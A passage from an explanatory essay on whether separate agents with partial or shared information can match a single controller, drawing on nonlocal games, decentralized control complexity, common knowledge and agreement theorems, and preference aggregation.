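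## Proof that agents without shared observations fall short of one controller

The earlier example of the ants Left and Right supports lavalamp's second claim, that separate agents cannot simulate a unified mind. The ants can't follow the policy under which each steps forward only if there is food on the other's square. If each square holds food half the time, independently of the other, each ant guesses correctly half the time whatever it does, so no plan can make both ants correct more than half the time.

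Separate agents can also fail at tasks where neither agent's action has to reveal anything about what the other saw. These tasks avoid the possible objection that the ant example is unfair because it asks each ant to act on something it hasn't seen.

### A game for two ants

Suppose the colony scores a point when the two ants do the same thing, unless both squares hold food. In that case, it scores only if exactly one ant steps forward. This is the CHSH game, named after the physicists John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt. In *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies*, Cleve, Høyer and colleagues (2010) describe it as a game in which a referee sends each of two players a random bit and each player answers with a bit.

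A controller can score every time by sending only Right forward when both squares hold food and making both ants wait otherwise.

To see how well the ants can do by themselves, write 1 for stepping and 0 for waiting. Let L₀ be Left's action when its square is empty and L₁ its action when it sees food, and define R₀ and R₁ in the same way for Right. The ants score in all four cases only if these conditions hold:

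| Left's square | Right's square | Condition for a point |
|---|---|---|
| empty | empty | L₀ + R₀ is even |
| empty | food | L₀ + R₁ is even |
| food | empty | L₁ + R₀ is even |
| food | food | L₁ + R₁ is odd |

Each of the four numbers appears in two of the four sums, so the sums must add up to an even total. But the conditions require three even sums and one odd sum, which add up to an odd total. Every joint policy therefore fails in at least one case. Since the four cases are equally likely, the ants score at most 3/4 of the time. They can reach 3/4 by always waiting, which fails only when both squares hold food.

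Shared randomness doesn't help the ants, just as it didn't help the two provers, because an average of scores that are all 3/4 or less is also 3/4 or less.

If Left can tell Right whether it sees food, using a one-bit message, the ants can score every time, just as the controller does. Left always waits, and Right steps forward only if both squares hold food.

### What entangled particles add

The ants can beat 3/4 without a message if each carries one particle of an entangled pair. Each ant measures its particle at an angle that depends on its own square, then waits or steps depending on whether the result is 0 or 1. For the pair that Cleve and colleagues use, the two results agree with a probability equal to the squared cosine of the difference between the angles.

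Left measures at 0° if its square is empty and at 45° if it sees food. Right measures at 22.5° if its square is empty and at −22.5° if it sees food. In the three cases where the ants should do the same thing, the angles differ by 22.5°, so the ants agree with probability cos²(22.5°), or about 0.854. When both squares hold food, the angles differ by 67.5°, and the ants disagree with the same probability. Boris Tsirelson proved that no entangled strategy can do better. Physicists have played the game with players too far apart to communicate in time, and *Beware of Greeks bearing entanglement* (2022) cites their results as evidence that winning more than 3/4 of the time is physically possible.

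The size of the advantage depends on the game. In one game that Cleve and colleagues describe, two players claim to have coloured the corners of a triangle with two colours so that no neighbouring corners match. The referee asks each player about one corner, much as the verifier did with the map of four countries. In another, the magic square game, the players claim to have filled a three-by-three grid with zeros and ones so that every row has an even sum and every column an odd one. No such grid exists, because the rows would make the total even and the columns would make it odd. One player fills in a row or column, the other fills in one cell of it, and they must agree on that cell.

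| Game | Separate players | Separate players with entanglement | One controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHSH | 0.750 | 0.854 | 1 |
| Triangle | 0.833 | 0.933 | 1 |
| Magic square | 0.944 | 1 | 1 |

Players who share entangled particles can always win the magic square game without communicating, just as a single controller would. But measuring a particle sends no message, so entanglement doesn't help an ant that has to act on what is on the other ant's square.

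*Nonlocal Games Through Communication Complexity and Quantum Cryptography* (2025) also considers players with the hypothetical devices mentioned earlier, which coordinate answers but can't carry messages. These players would always win the triangle game without learning each other's questions. Players without the devices can't always win because they can't coordinate their answers closely enough.

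### Why planning for several agents is harder

Most teams act more than once, and what they do changes what they later see. The standard model of this is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, work first presented in 2000, define it for m agents by

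- a finite set of states that the world can be in, with a starting state
- a set of actions for each agent
- P(s′ | s, a¹, …, aᵐ), the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the agents take actions a¹ to aᵐ
- O(o¹, …, oᵐ | a¹, …, aᵐ, s′), the probability that the agents then observe o¹ to oᵐ
- R(s, a¹, …, aᵐ), the expected reward, which the whole team shares

A planner who knows all of this has to determine, before the agents start, whether any joint policy earns an expected total reward of at least K within T steps. With one agent, this is planning for a single controller that can't see everything.

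Planning for a team can be harder than planning for one controller, even though the team has fewer joint policies to compare (16 for Left and Right, 256 for the controller). The controller's planner can treat each row of the table separately, since the orders for one row don't restrict the orders for another. But each ant's choice affects two rows, so the team's planner has to consider the rows together. In the CHSH game, the team's planner can satisfy any three of the four conditions, but doing so always breaks the fourth.

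A planner for a single controller can start at the last step and work backwards, finding the best action for each set of beliefs the controller might have at each step. Mahajan and Mannan (2013), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, explain why this doesn't carry over directly to teams. What one agent should expect depends on the other agents' policies, which the planner hasn't chosen yet. The planner could instead improve one agent's policy at a time while holding the others fixed, but this can stop at a joint policy that no agent can improve alone and that is arbitrarily worse than the best one.

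Planning for one agent was already known to be PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. Bernstein and colleagues proved that planning for two or more agents is NEXP-complete. PSPACE and NEXP are also the classes of problems that a verifier can check with one prover and with several, respectively, and the proof resembles the questioning of two suspects.

The proof uses a puzzle about tiling a huge square floor with several types of tile, under rules about which types may lie side by side or one above the other. A floor about a million tiles wide and a million long has about a trillion positions, but stating one takes only 40 binary digits. In the team problem, two positions are picked at random, and each agent sees one of them and names a tile for it. The team loses a point if the agents name different tiles for the same position, if their tiles for neighbouring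 positions break the rules, or if an agent names the wrong tile for the starting corner.

The agents can be sure of losing nothing only if they have agreed on a correct tiling of the whole floor. An algorithm that solves the planning problem could therefore also decide whether the floor can be tiled, which is an NEXP-complete problem. A controller that saw both positions would have a much easier task, because it would only need to name two tiles that fit together.

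Therefore, no method can solve every such team problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Bernstein and colleagues expect the worst cases to take doubly exponential time, whereas known methods for one agent take exponential time. The comparison with one agent depends on the unproved belief that NEXP is larger than PSPACE. It also concerns the worst cases, and some team problems are much easier. For example, the colony that gained a point for each ant stepping onto food needed hardly any planning.

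### When messages are free

In *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011, first published in 2002), Pynadath and Tambe add messages to this model. They prove that if messages carry no penalty and arrive instantly and without errors, a team can do no better than to have every agent report everything it observes. The argument resembles the proof that a controller can copy a group. An agent that receives full reports can work out which messages it would have received under any other arrangement, and act as it would have acted then.

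After these reports, every agent has the observations a single controller would have. Each can work out what the controller would do and carry out its own part. If the controller's policy is random, the agents also need shared randomness to coordinate their actions. The team then acts exactly as the controller would, so the second claim is false for teams that can communicate in this way. Planning for such a team is no harder than planning for one agent.

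Free communication makes planning easier only when agents have something to tell one another:

| What the agents observe | Planning without communication | Planning with free communication |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Each sees the whole state | P-complete | P-complete |
| Their observations together reveal the state | NEXP-complete for three or more agents | P-complete |
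| Their observations together may leave the state uncertain | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |

P-complete problems are the easiest in this table, since a computer can solve them in polynomial time. A computer can check a solution to an NP problem in polynomial time, but it may not be able to find one that quickly. Messages make no difference in the first two rows because agents who all see nothing, or all see everything, have nothing new to tell one another. When sending a message reduces the agents' reward, the general problem is again NEXP-complete, because each agent also has to decide which messages are worth sending.

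### Acting in order to inform

Agents that can't send messages may still inform one another through their ordinary actions, as ants do when they leave traces. In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published an example in which communicating through actions makes the best policies surprisingly complicated.

Two agents, here called Early and Late, try to bring a number to zero. The number starts at a random value with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, drawn from the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Early sees it exactly and may shift it. Late then sees the shifted number with a random error, which is also normally distributed and has a standard deviation of 1, and subtracts whatever it chooses. In the standard version,

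cost = 0.04 × (Early's shift)² + (what remains at the end)²

A single controller incurs no penalty because it sees the starting number, leaves it unchanged at the first step, and subtracts it at the second.

Early and Late can't do this, because Late doesn't know the exact number. If Early leaves the number alone, Late's best rule is to subtract 25/26 of its reading, and the average cost is 25/26, or about 0.962. If Early removes the whole number, the average cost is 0.04 × 25 = 1. In both cases the rules are linear, meaning each agent's move is a fixed multiple of what it sees. The best pair of linear rules has an average cost of 0.96, only slightly less than when Early does nothing.

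Early can do better by making the number easier for Late to read. Suppose Early shifts every positive number to 5 and every negative number to −5. The average squared shift is about 10.1, which adds 0.404 to the cost. Late then only has to tell 5 from −5, and an error with a standard deviation of 1 almost never makes it confuse them. Late can therefore remove nearly all of the number, so the total cost is about 0.404.

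| Arrangement | Average cost |
|---|---|
| One controller that receives both observations | 0 |
| Best known rules for separate agents | about 0.167 |
| Early shifts the number to 5 or −5 | 0.404 |
| Best linear rules for separate agents | 0.96 |

The best rules known use the same idea with more levels, so that Early usually has to make a smaller shift. Witsenhausen showed that linear rules, which are optimal in problems of this kind for a single controller with perfect recall, are not always optimal for two agents. Early's shifts change the number and also communicate its value to Late. A single controller would remember the number, so its shifts wouldn't need to communicate it.

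Traces can therefore make up for much of what separate agents lack, but in this example no known way of using them brings the total penalty close to zero. Every shift Early makes adds to the penalty, and Late never reads the result perfectly.

### An imaginary coordinator

Many teams share only some observations. Suppose Left and Right each see their own square, and both see whether it is raining. Each ant's policy now has four entries, so each ant has 16 policies and there are 256 joint policies.

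Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, plan for such teams by imagining a coordinator that sees only what all the agents see. Here, it sees whether it is raining but sees neither ant's square. Because Left's best move may depend on Left's square, the coordinator gives each ant a prescription instead of a fixed order. A prescription is a rule such as "step forward only if you see food". Each ant has four possible prescriptions, so there are 16 pairs. A planner can compare the 16 pairs once for rainy weather and once for dry weather, for a total of 32 comparisons instead of 256.

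In symbols, if C is what both ants have seen and Yⁱ is what only ant i has seen, the coordinator follows a rule d that chooses two prescriptions, and each ant applies its own to get its action Uⁱ:

(Γ¹, Γ²) = d(C) and Uⁱ = Γⁱ(Yⁱ)

The coordinator doesn't have to exist, because its choice depends only on the weather, which both ants can see. Each ant can work out both prescriptions and follow its own, as long as they both do the calculation in the same way, including how they choose between equally good options. Nayyar and colleagues prove that this also works over many steps. Every joint policy corresponds to a coordinator policy with the same expected cost, and vice versa.

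The coordinator tracks how likely each state of the world is and what each agent may privately know. Suppose the ants can see each other's moves, and Left's prescription was to step forward only if it saw food. If Left steps forward, everyone learns that its square held food. If the prescription had been to step forward regardless, they would learn nothing from the same step. The agents therefore have to remember the prescriptions as well as the moves.

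Mahajan and Mannan explain that the coordinator can use only common knowledge because, if Left used a private observation to work out the prescriptions, Right might arrive at different ones. But acting only on common knowledge would waste the agents' private observations, so the coordinator prescribes rules instead of actions, and each agent applies its rule to what it has observed.

A team of separate agents can simulate one mind, but that mind sees only what they share. If they share every observation, no agent has private information, so the prescriptions become plain orders and the coordinator is a single controller. If they share nothing, the coordinator must choose every prescription in advance and never receives any observations. If each agent learns what the others saw after a fixed delay, the coordinator's information is always a few steps old, although each agent can still use its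 own latest observations. This supports the suggestion in *AI Challenge Ants* that the difference between a group and a unified mind is one of degree.

The hardest problems stay hard with this method because the number of possible prescriptions grows very fast. An ant that remembers ten private yes-or-no observations needs a prescription covering 2¹⁰ = 1,024 histories. If the ant can only step or wait, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible prescriptions.

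Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, build on this method to study agents that also learn what to share, with a penalty for sharing. They show that planning is intractable in general when one agent's action can affect what a second agent sees, but the second doesn't know what the first knew. Witsenhausen's example has this feature, because Late sees the result of Early's shift without seeing the starting number. When the later agent has the earlier one's information and some further conditions hold, Liu and colleagues can solve several kinds of problem much faster.

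### A gap that waiting does not close

Even agents that pass on everything they see can still do worse than a single controller if their messages take time. Carpentiero, Scala and colleagues prove this in *A Fundamental Limit in Decentralized Decision-Making* (draft dated September 2026) for networks of agents that must decide which of several explanations of their observations is true. Every agent receives a new observation at each step and can send messages of any length to its neighbours. Reports from a direct neighbour arrive within the same step, and each further link adds a step. The controller receives every observation immediately.

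One of their examples has 25 agents in a ring, each of which hears from only one neighbour. News from that neighbour is up to date, news from the next agent along is one step old, and so on up to the farthest agent, whose news is 23 steps old. Each agent therefore lacks 1 + 2 + … + 23 = 276 of the observations that the controller has. This number stays the same however long the agents run.

The agents have to decide whether their readings, which have a standard deviation of 1, average 0 or about 0.32. Over a long run, each additional reading reduces the probability of a wrong decision by about 1.25 per cent. An agent that is 276 readings short is therefore about 31 times (e^(276 × 0.0125)) as likely to be wrong as the controller. Carpentiero and colleagues describe the gap in their plot as about two orders of magnitude, which is more than their own formula gives.

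An agent in the ring is about 11 steps behind the controller, because 276 missing readings divided by 25 agents is 11.04. After 111 steps, it is about as accurate as the controller was after 100. The delay grows roughly in proportion to the size of the ring. In networks with random links, where most agents are only a few links apart, it grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of agents.

The gap is a ratio between two error probabilities that both shrink towards zero. If the controller is wrong once in a million times, an agent in the ring is wrong about 31 times in a million, which may not matter in practice. The gap also depends on the task. When agents estimate a quantity and are scored by average squared error, that error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 divided by the number of readings, so a delay of 11 steps matters less and less, and a network can eventually match a controller.

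The proof assumes that observations are independent across agents and steps, that each agent's observations follow the same distribution at every step, and that the agents together have enough information to tell the explanations apart. It also requires a route from every agent to every other, and some technical conditions on the distributions. Agents that relay every observation they receive reach the limit exactly, so the gap comes entirely from delay. Agents that repeatedly average their beliefs with their neighbours', a common alternative, do worse, partly because an agent can count the same evidence more than once when it arrives by several routes.

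If every agent heard directly from every other, no report would be late and the gap would disappear. It would also disappear if new observations stopped arriving, because every agent would have the same observations as the controller once the last reports had travelled around the ring.

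## What counts as the same information

Once the last reports have travelled around the ring, every agent has the controller's observations, but an agent may not know whether the others have them yet. Lavalamp's third claim, that separate agents with simultaneous access to all of a unified mind's information cease to be separate, doesn't distinguish between having the information and knowing that the others have it. "The same information" can mean several things, and some of them unite a group much less than others.

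### What a group can know

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, set out definitions for networks of computers that apply equally well to ants. For a fact φ,

- a group has distributed knowledge of φ (Dφ) if someone who knew everything that each member knows would know φ
- everyone knows φ (Eφ) if each member knows it
- a group has common knowledge of φ (Cφ) if everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on without end.

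If Left sees food and Right sees an empty square, they have distributed knowledge that exactly one square holds food, although neither of them knows it. Each kind of knowledge implies the weaker ones:

Cφ ⇒ … ⇒ EEφ ⇒ Eφ ⇒ Dφ

The levels coincide if the agents all read one shared memory and know only what they read there. The third claim is most plausible for such agents. When each agent has its own memory and learns about the others' memories through messages, the levels differ.

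An old puzzle shows that the difference affects what agents can do. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. They answer truthfully and at the same time. The first time, both say no. Alice then reasons that if her own forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and known that he was muddy. Since he said no, she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and the second time both say yes.

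Both children could see mud before their father spoke, so he announced something they already knew. But without the announcement, they would keep answering no forever. Alice thought she might be clean, in which case Bob would not have known that anyone was muddy. After the announcement, she knew that he knew. Telling each child the same thing in private would not have helped. Each additional muddy child adds another level of "everyone knows that everyone knows" to what the puzzle requires.

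### Two generals and a messenger

Some tasks require every level. In the coordinated attack problem, two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have no plan yet, and neither will attack without being sure the other will too. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture the messenger.

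General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know it arrived, so B sends a confirmation. The confirmation also arrives, but B doesn't know that, and B knows that A won't attack without it. A could confirm the confirmation, but then A wouldn't know whether B had received that message.

Halpern and Moses prove by induction on the number of delivered messages that no exchange is long enough for the generals to coordinate an attack. If no message arrives, there is no attack. Assume that no plan can produce an attack after k deliveries, and suppose that some plan produces one after k + 1. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so that general would also attack if it were lost. Since the plan guarantees that nobody attacks alone, the other general must attack in that case too. The plan would then produce an attack after only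 k deliveries, which contradicts the assumption. A plan that rules out lone attacks therefore never leads to an attack, even if every messenger gets through.

An attack with this guarantee would require common knowledge that both generals were attacking, and each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge about what the other general knows. More generally, when any message might fail, communication can't make a fact common knowledge unless it would have become common knowledge without any messages. Two generals who can see the same clock have common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock, but they can't get common knowledge of a plan from a messenger who might not arrive.

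The generals require certainty, but Halpern and Moses point out that they could settle for a high probability of attacking together. Suppose the messenger gets through 99 times in 100. If A sends him once and attacks whether or not he arrives, and B attacks only if he does, A attacks alone once in 100 times.

### The same problem with payoffs

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) uses payoffs instead of requiring certainty. Two players want to coordinate, but only one of them learns which of two games they are playing. A version with the two generals and invented numbers shows how the argument works.

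The enemy is strong with probability 3/4 and weak with probability 1/4, and only general A can see which. If the enemy is weak, A's computer emails general B's, and each computer then automatically confirms every message it receives until one gets lost. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost. Each general sees how many messages their own computer has sent. A general who attacks gains 1 if the enemy is weak and the other general also attacks, and otherwise loses 2. A general who stays in camp gains 0.

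If A sees a strong enemy, A stays in camp. If B receives no email, the enemy is almost certainly strong, so B stays too. Now suppose A's computer has sent one email and received no confirmation. Either the email got lost, which had a probability of 0.01, or the confirmation did, which had a probability of 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The first is slightly more likely, with a probability of about 0.5025, and in that case B has no email and is staying in camp. The most A can expect from attacking is therefore

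0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 2 ≈ −0.51

and A does better to stay. If B's computer has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more, B faces the same odds about A and also stays. The argument continues in this way however many messages have arrived. On average 99 get through before one fails, so the generals usually both know that the enemy is weak, and know that they know it through dozens of levels. Neither attacks. If the enemy's weakness were common knowledge, each could attack in the expectation that the other would.

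This result depends on who loses when one general attacks alone. In the game, a general who stays in camp loses nothing when the other is defeated. Suppose instead that the generals are a team, which loses 2 if only one of them attacks. They can agree that A will attack whenever the enemy is weak and B will attack after receiving any email. Against a weak enemy they then score 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97 on average, while a single controller would score 1. If A hears no confirmation, attacking is still better than staying, because B may already be attacking. A team without common knowledge can therefore come close to the controller's score, although it can't simulate the controller in every situation.

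How the news arrives also matters. *Faulty Communication* reports that Rubinstein's conclusion still holds with more realistic timing of messages and with more than two players. But *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) describes a variant in which a mediator informs both players in the same way and they can coordinate. With the original payoffs, suppose a scout emails each general separately when the enemy is weak, and each email has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost. A general who receives one can be 99 per cent sure that the other has too. If the other attacks on receiving an email, attacking is worth 0.97 on average, so both can attack, although neither knows that the other knows the enemy is weak. But in Rubinstein's game, a general who stops receiving confirmations always has to consider it slightly more likely than not that the other is one message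 behind.

### What turns provide

The commenters in *AI Challenge Ants* disagreed about whether it mattered that the game has turns. Turns are valuable at least for separate agents, because they let every agent's information change at the same moment. Halpern and Moses prove that this must happen when a fact becomes common knowledge in a group. Every member then knows that the fact is common knowledge, and no member can know this before the others do.

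Even a little uncertainty about timing can prevent this. Suppose one computer sends another a message that doesn't state when it was sent, and both know that it arrives either at once or after exactly one second. The sender has to wait one second to be sure that the receiver has it. The receiver can't tell whether the message was delayed, so it has to wait one second after the arrival to be sure that the sender is sure. Each further level takes another second, so the message never becomes common knowledge. If delivery always took exactly one second, the message would become common knowledge after one second. The same would happen with an uncertain delivery time if both computers could read the same clock and the message stated when it was sent.

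Turns act as such a clock. If every ant received the whole map at the start of each turn, each would know that all the others had it before anyone moved. Halpern and Moses derive the exact rule that if everyone is guaranteed to know a fact whenever it is true, then it is common knowledge whenever it is true. Agents with guaranteed simultaneous access to the same observations therefore don't need to confirm that the others have them, because "everyone knows" and "common knowledge" differ only where someone might have missed something.

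Agents in a real-time system can imitate turns if they share a clock and every report is guaranteed to arrive within a time limit they all know. They wait until the limit has passed and then act. Under these conditions, it is enough for all the information to arrive before the decision is due.

No two clocks match perfectly, and Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, neither practical computer networks nor people can gain common knowledge of anything new. This partly supports the participant who thought it would be significant if nothing could act as a unified mind in real time. But a weaker condition is often enough. If all the agents are certain to learn a fact within some short interval, they can guarantee that they will act on it within that interval of one another. Two ants whose steps are a millisecond apart will usually do as well as two that step together.

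### Agreeing without pooling

Agents can also have common knowledge of one another's conclusions without sharing the observations behind them. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) considers two people who start with the same probabilities, called a common prior. Each then makes private observations and arrives at a new probability for some event, called a posterior. The paper proves that if both posteriors are common knowledge, they must be equal, even if the two people have seen different evidence. This result assumes that both people update their probabilities correctly and that each knows what the other would observe in each possible situation.

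The proof needs only a few lines. Let P be the set of situations that are still possible as far as common knowledge goes. Divide P according to what the first person might have observed. Her posterior for the event A is q₁ in every part of P, because otherwise it would not be common knowledge. The probability of A within P as a whole is therefore also q₁, which means that

p(A and P) = q₁ × p(P)

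Dividing P according to what the second person might have observed gives p(A and P) = q₂ × p(P) in the same way, so q₁ = q₂.

Two people can know each other's posterior probabilities and still disagree, as an example adapted from Aumann shows. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Alice and Bob each judge how likely it is to be a 1 or a 4. Alice learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and Bob learns only whether it is the 4. If the card is the 1, Alice's probability is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3. Alice can work out Bob's because she knows the card isn't the 4, and Bob can work out Alice's because it is 1/2 whether the card is low or high.

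But their probabilities aren't common knowledge. Bob thinks the card might be the 3, and if it were, Alice couldn't tell whether his probability was 1/3 or 1. If they speak in turn, Bob's "1/3" publicly rules out the 4. Alice would then say "0" if the card were the 3, so her "1/2" rules out the 3 as well, and Bob changes his answer to 1/2. As with the muddy children, saying aloud what the other person already knows can change what they believe.

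Here they end up with the probability they would have reached by pooling their observations, but this doesn't always happen. Suppose Left and Right each see one fair coin, and the question is whether the coins match. Each ant gives a match a probability of 1/2, whatever its own coin shows. Both know this in advance, so their agreement is common knowledge, and they could repeat "1/2" forever without learning anything. A single controller with both observations would always answer correctly, while each ant would be right half the time.

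*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proves that two people with a common prior and finitely many possible observations always reach agreement if they take turns announcing their probabilities. It also shows that cases like the coins, where the agreed probability differs from the pooled one, are rare. Even a slight bias in the coins removes the difference. If each coin lands heads with probability 0.51, an ant that sees heads says 0.51 and one that sees tails says 0.49. Either number reveals the coin, so the other ant knows whether the two match. This works only if the ants report precise numbers. If they rounded to the nearest tenth, both would say 0.5 and neither would learn anything.

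Agreement may not be final. In *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023), two people take turns giving their probability for an event. The first four answers are all 1/4, and then both people say 3/4. The first answer reveals nothing, because the speaker would have said 1/4 whatever they had observed. Each of the next three shows that the speaker hasn't seen anything that would make them certain, and after the fourth the listener has ruled out enough possibilities to switch to 3/4. Someone who heard only the first four answers might wrongly conclude that the two had nothing left to learn from each other.

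Reaching agreement takes surprisingly little communication. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), proves that two agents can agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of messages of order

1 / (δε²)

and each message can be as short as two bits. To agree to within 0.1 with a probability of 95 per cent, they need some multiple of 1/(0.05 × 0.01) = 2,000 messages. The number doesn't depend on how much each agent knows. By contrast, if each agent holds n bits and they want to approximate a typical function of both sets, they have to exchange a number of bits that grows in proportion to n. Agreement is cheaper because the agents only have to match each other, and they can do that while both are far from the pooled answer.

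Some kinds of evidence also bring them close to that answer. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows that this happens under a condition called rectangle substitutes, which roughly means that one agent's information is worth less to someone who already has the other's. The coins are the opposite, since each is worthless for this question until you know the other. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies agents who exchange opinions about the best action until they agree. The value they get from agreeing falls exponentially as the decision requires more communication.

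### The same data, but different abilities

Suppose two agents read the same very large number, the product of two primes, from a shared memory, and only one of them can factor it. In Halpern and Moses's main definition, an agent knows everything that follows from its information, however long it would take to work out. The factors are therefore common knowledge, although one agent can't name them. That agent could not carry out a controller's policy of opening a lock by entering the smaller factor. Halpern and Moses acknowledge that their definition ignores computing power, and that a different one may be needed when knowledge has to correspond to what an agent can do.

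Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure information relative to an observer. Let V be the set of prediction rules the observer is able to use. The usable information that X carries about Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y) is the observer's uncertainty about Y when it uses the best rule in V without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is its uncertainty when it uses the best rule in V and sees X. For example, let X be the large number and Y the last digit of its smaller factor. That digit must be 1, 3, 7 or 9, and if all four are about equally likely, the uncertainty is 2 bits. For the agent that can factor, X carries 2 bits of usable information about Y. For the other it carries almost none, as far as anyone knows.

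*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the example of encryption, which reduces the information that a reader without the key can use. Decrypting the text restores that information. If V contains every possible rule, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information.

Xu and colleagues point out that computation can create usable information, which violates the data processing inequality. Tran and Kiela relied on that inequality to show that a group's messages can't carry more information about the answer than the full context. But the messages can carry more usable information. A message that states the factors gives 2 bits of it to an agent that can't factor, while the number itself gives that agent almost none. The proof that a controller can copy a group still holds, because it assumes the controller can do every calculation the group's members can.

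*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) introduced a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) describes the rest of the information as "time-bounded entropy", which the observer can't distinguish from noise with the computing power it has. An agent with enough computing power could therefore find structure in a stream of digits from a simple but slow program, even if the stream looks like pure noise to an agent with less.

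### The same map, but different places

Two ants can have the same map and read it equally well without either knowing its own location on the map. The philosopher David Lewis gave an extreme example in 1979. Two gods know every fact about their world, including that one god lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither knows which of the two he is.

This kind of ignorance can stop agents from acting as one. Suppose Left and Right can't see their own squares, but both receive a map that shows food on the left square only. A controller would order Left to step and Right to wait. The ants can do the same if each knows whether it is Left or Right. If neither knows, and both run the same program, they have to follow the same rule. A fixed rule makes both step or both wait. If each steps with probability q, independently of the other, the chance that Left steps and Right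 waits is

q(1 − q)

which is never more than 1/4. The forgetful driver had a similar problem, because he knew the order of the exits but not which one he had reached.

Halpern and Moses define what a group knows together by labelling each member's information with its owner's name. Without the labels, two ants' pooled observations might show only that one ant sees food and the other doesn't, without showing which is which. Likewise, an imaginary coordinator's prescriptions help an ant only if it knows which prescription is its own.

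Taken literally, the third claim requires too much. Agents with identical information, including about who and where they are, could not carry out a plan that gives them different tasks. To act as one controller, they need the same observations, but each must also know its own position. They are still separate in that each works out its own action, but together they do what the controller would have done.

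| What the agents share | Does sharing it make them act as one controller? |
|---|---|
| Distributed knowledge of a fact | No, because no single agent may know it |
| A fact that everyone knows | Not always, because an agent may doubt that the others know it and hold back |
| Common knowledge of a fact | Only in decisions that depend on nothing else |
| Common knowledge of every observation | Yes, if they also know their own positions, can do the necessary calculations, and have the same aims and priors |
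| Every observation, but at slightly different times | Nearly, if small differences in timing don't matter |
| The same probability for an event | No, because their observations may still differ |
| The same data, but not the same ability to use it | No, unless the abler agents pass on what they work out |
| The same map, without knowing their own places on it | Only when every agent has the same task |

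## Agents with the same information but different aims or beliefs

Two chess players see the same board, and each knows that the other sees it. They know which side they are playing and may be equally good at working out what follows from a position. But they don't act as a single controller would. A controller that moved both colours and wanted Black to win could have Black give checkmate on the second move.

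A controller can copy the two players, as it can copy any group, but no single aim explains both players' moves. Suppose a win counts 1, a draw 1/2 and a loss 0, and the controller tries to maximize the sum of both players' scores. The sum is 1 in every game, so the controller has no reason to prefer one move to another. If it counts White's score more heavily, it should choose Black's moves to help White win.

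A comment on Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), a dialogue about agents made up of other agents, proposes a test for whether a set of agents acts with one aim. A choice passes if some combination of beliefs and utilities would make it better than every alternative, where utilities are numbers that measure how much an agent wants each outcome. Suppose two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, the other wins if they differ, and each decides by tossing a fair coin. Tossing can be the best choice for either player if that player believes the opponent will anticipate any predictable choice, so each player passes the test alone. Together, the two tosses produce each of the four results with probability 1/4. The pair fails the test because a single agent controlling both coins could do at least as well by picking its preferred result outright, whatever its utilities.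 If both players showed heads without tossing, the pair would pass too.

### When a group has one set of aims

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi found conditions under which a group does behave as if it had one set of aims. The members agree on how likely each outcome is under each option. Each member maximises expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and so does the group. The group also respects unanimity, so it prefers an option whenever every member prefers it, and ranks two options equally whenever every member does. Under these conditions the group maximises a weighted sum of the members' utilities, which for two members is

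U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

In an example from *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. If Alice's weight is w and Bob's is 1 − w, splitting the cake is worth 20 and giving Alice all of it is worth 30w. The robot therefore splits the cake unless one person's weight is above 2/3.

A graph shows why such weights exist. Its axes are Alice's and Bob's expected utilities, and each policy the robot could follow is a point. Because the robot can also choose between policies at random, the points fill a shape without dents. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one person without being worse for the other. These policies lie on the upper right edge of the shape. Each of them has a straight line through it that touches the shape without cutting into it, and the slope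 of that line gives the weights.

The theorem does not determine the weights. As Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, a machine that serves one party and ignores the other is also Pareto-optimal, but nobody would expect two nations to agree to share one like that.

### Two men who both expect to win

People who have seen the same evidence may still disagree about probabilities if they started with different priors. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) imagine two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn, although either can back down. One will win and the other will die, and each is confident of winning.

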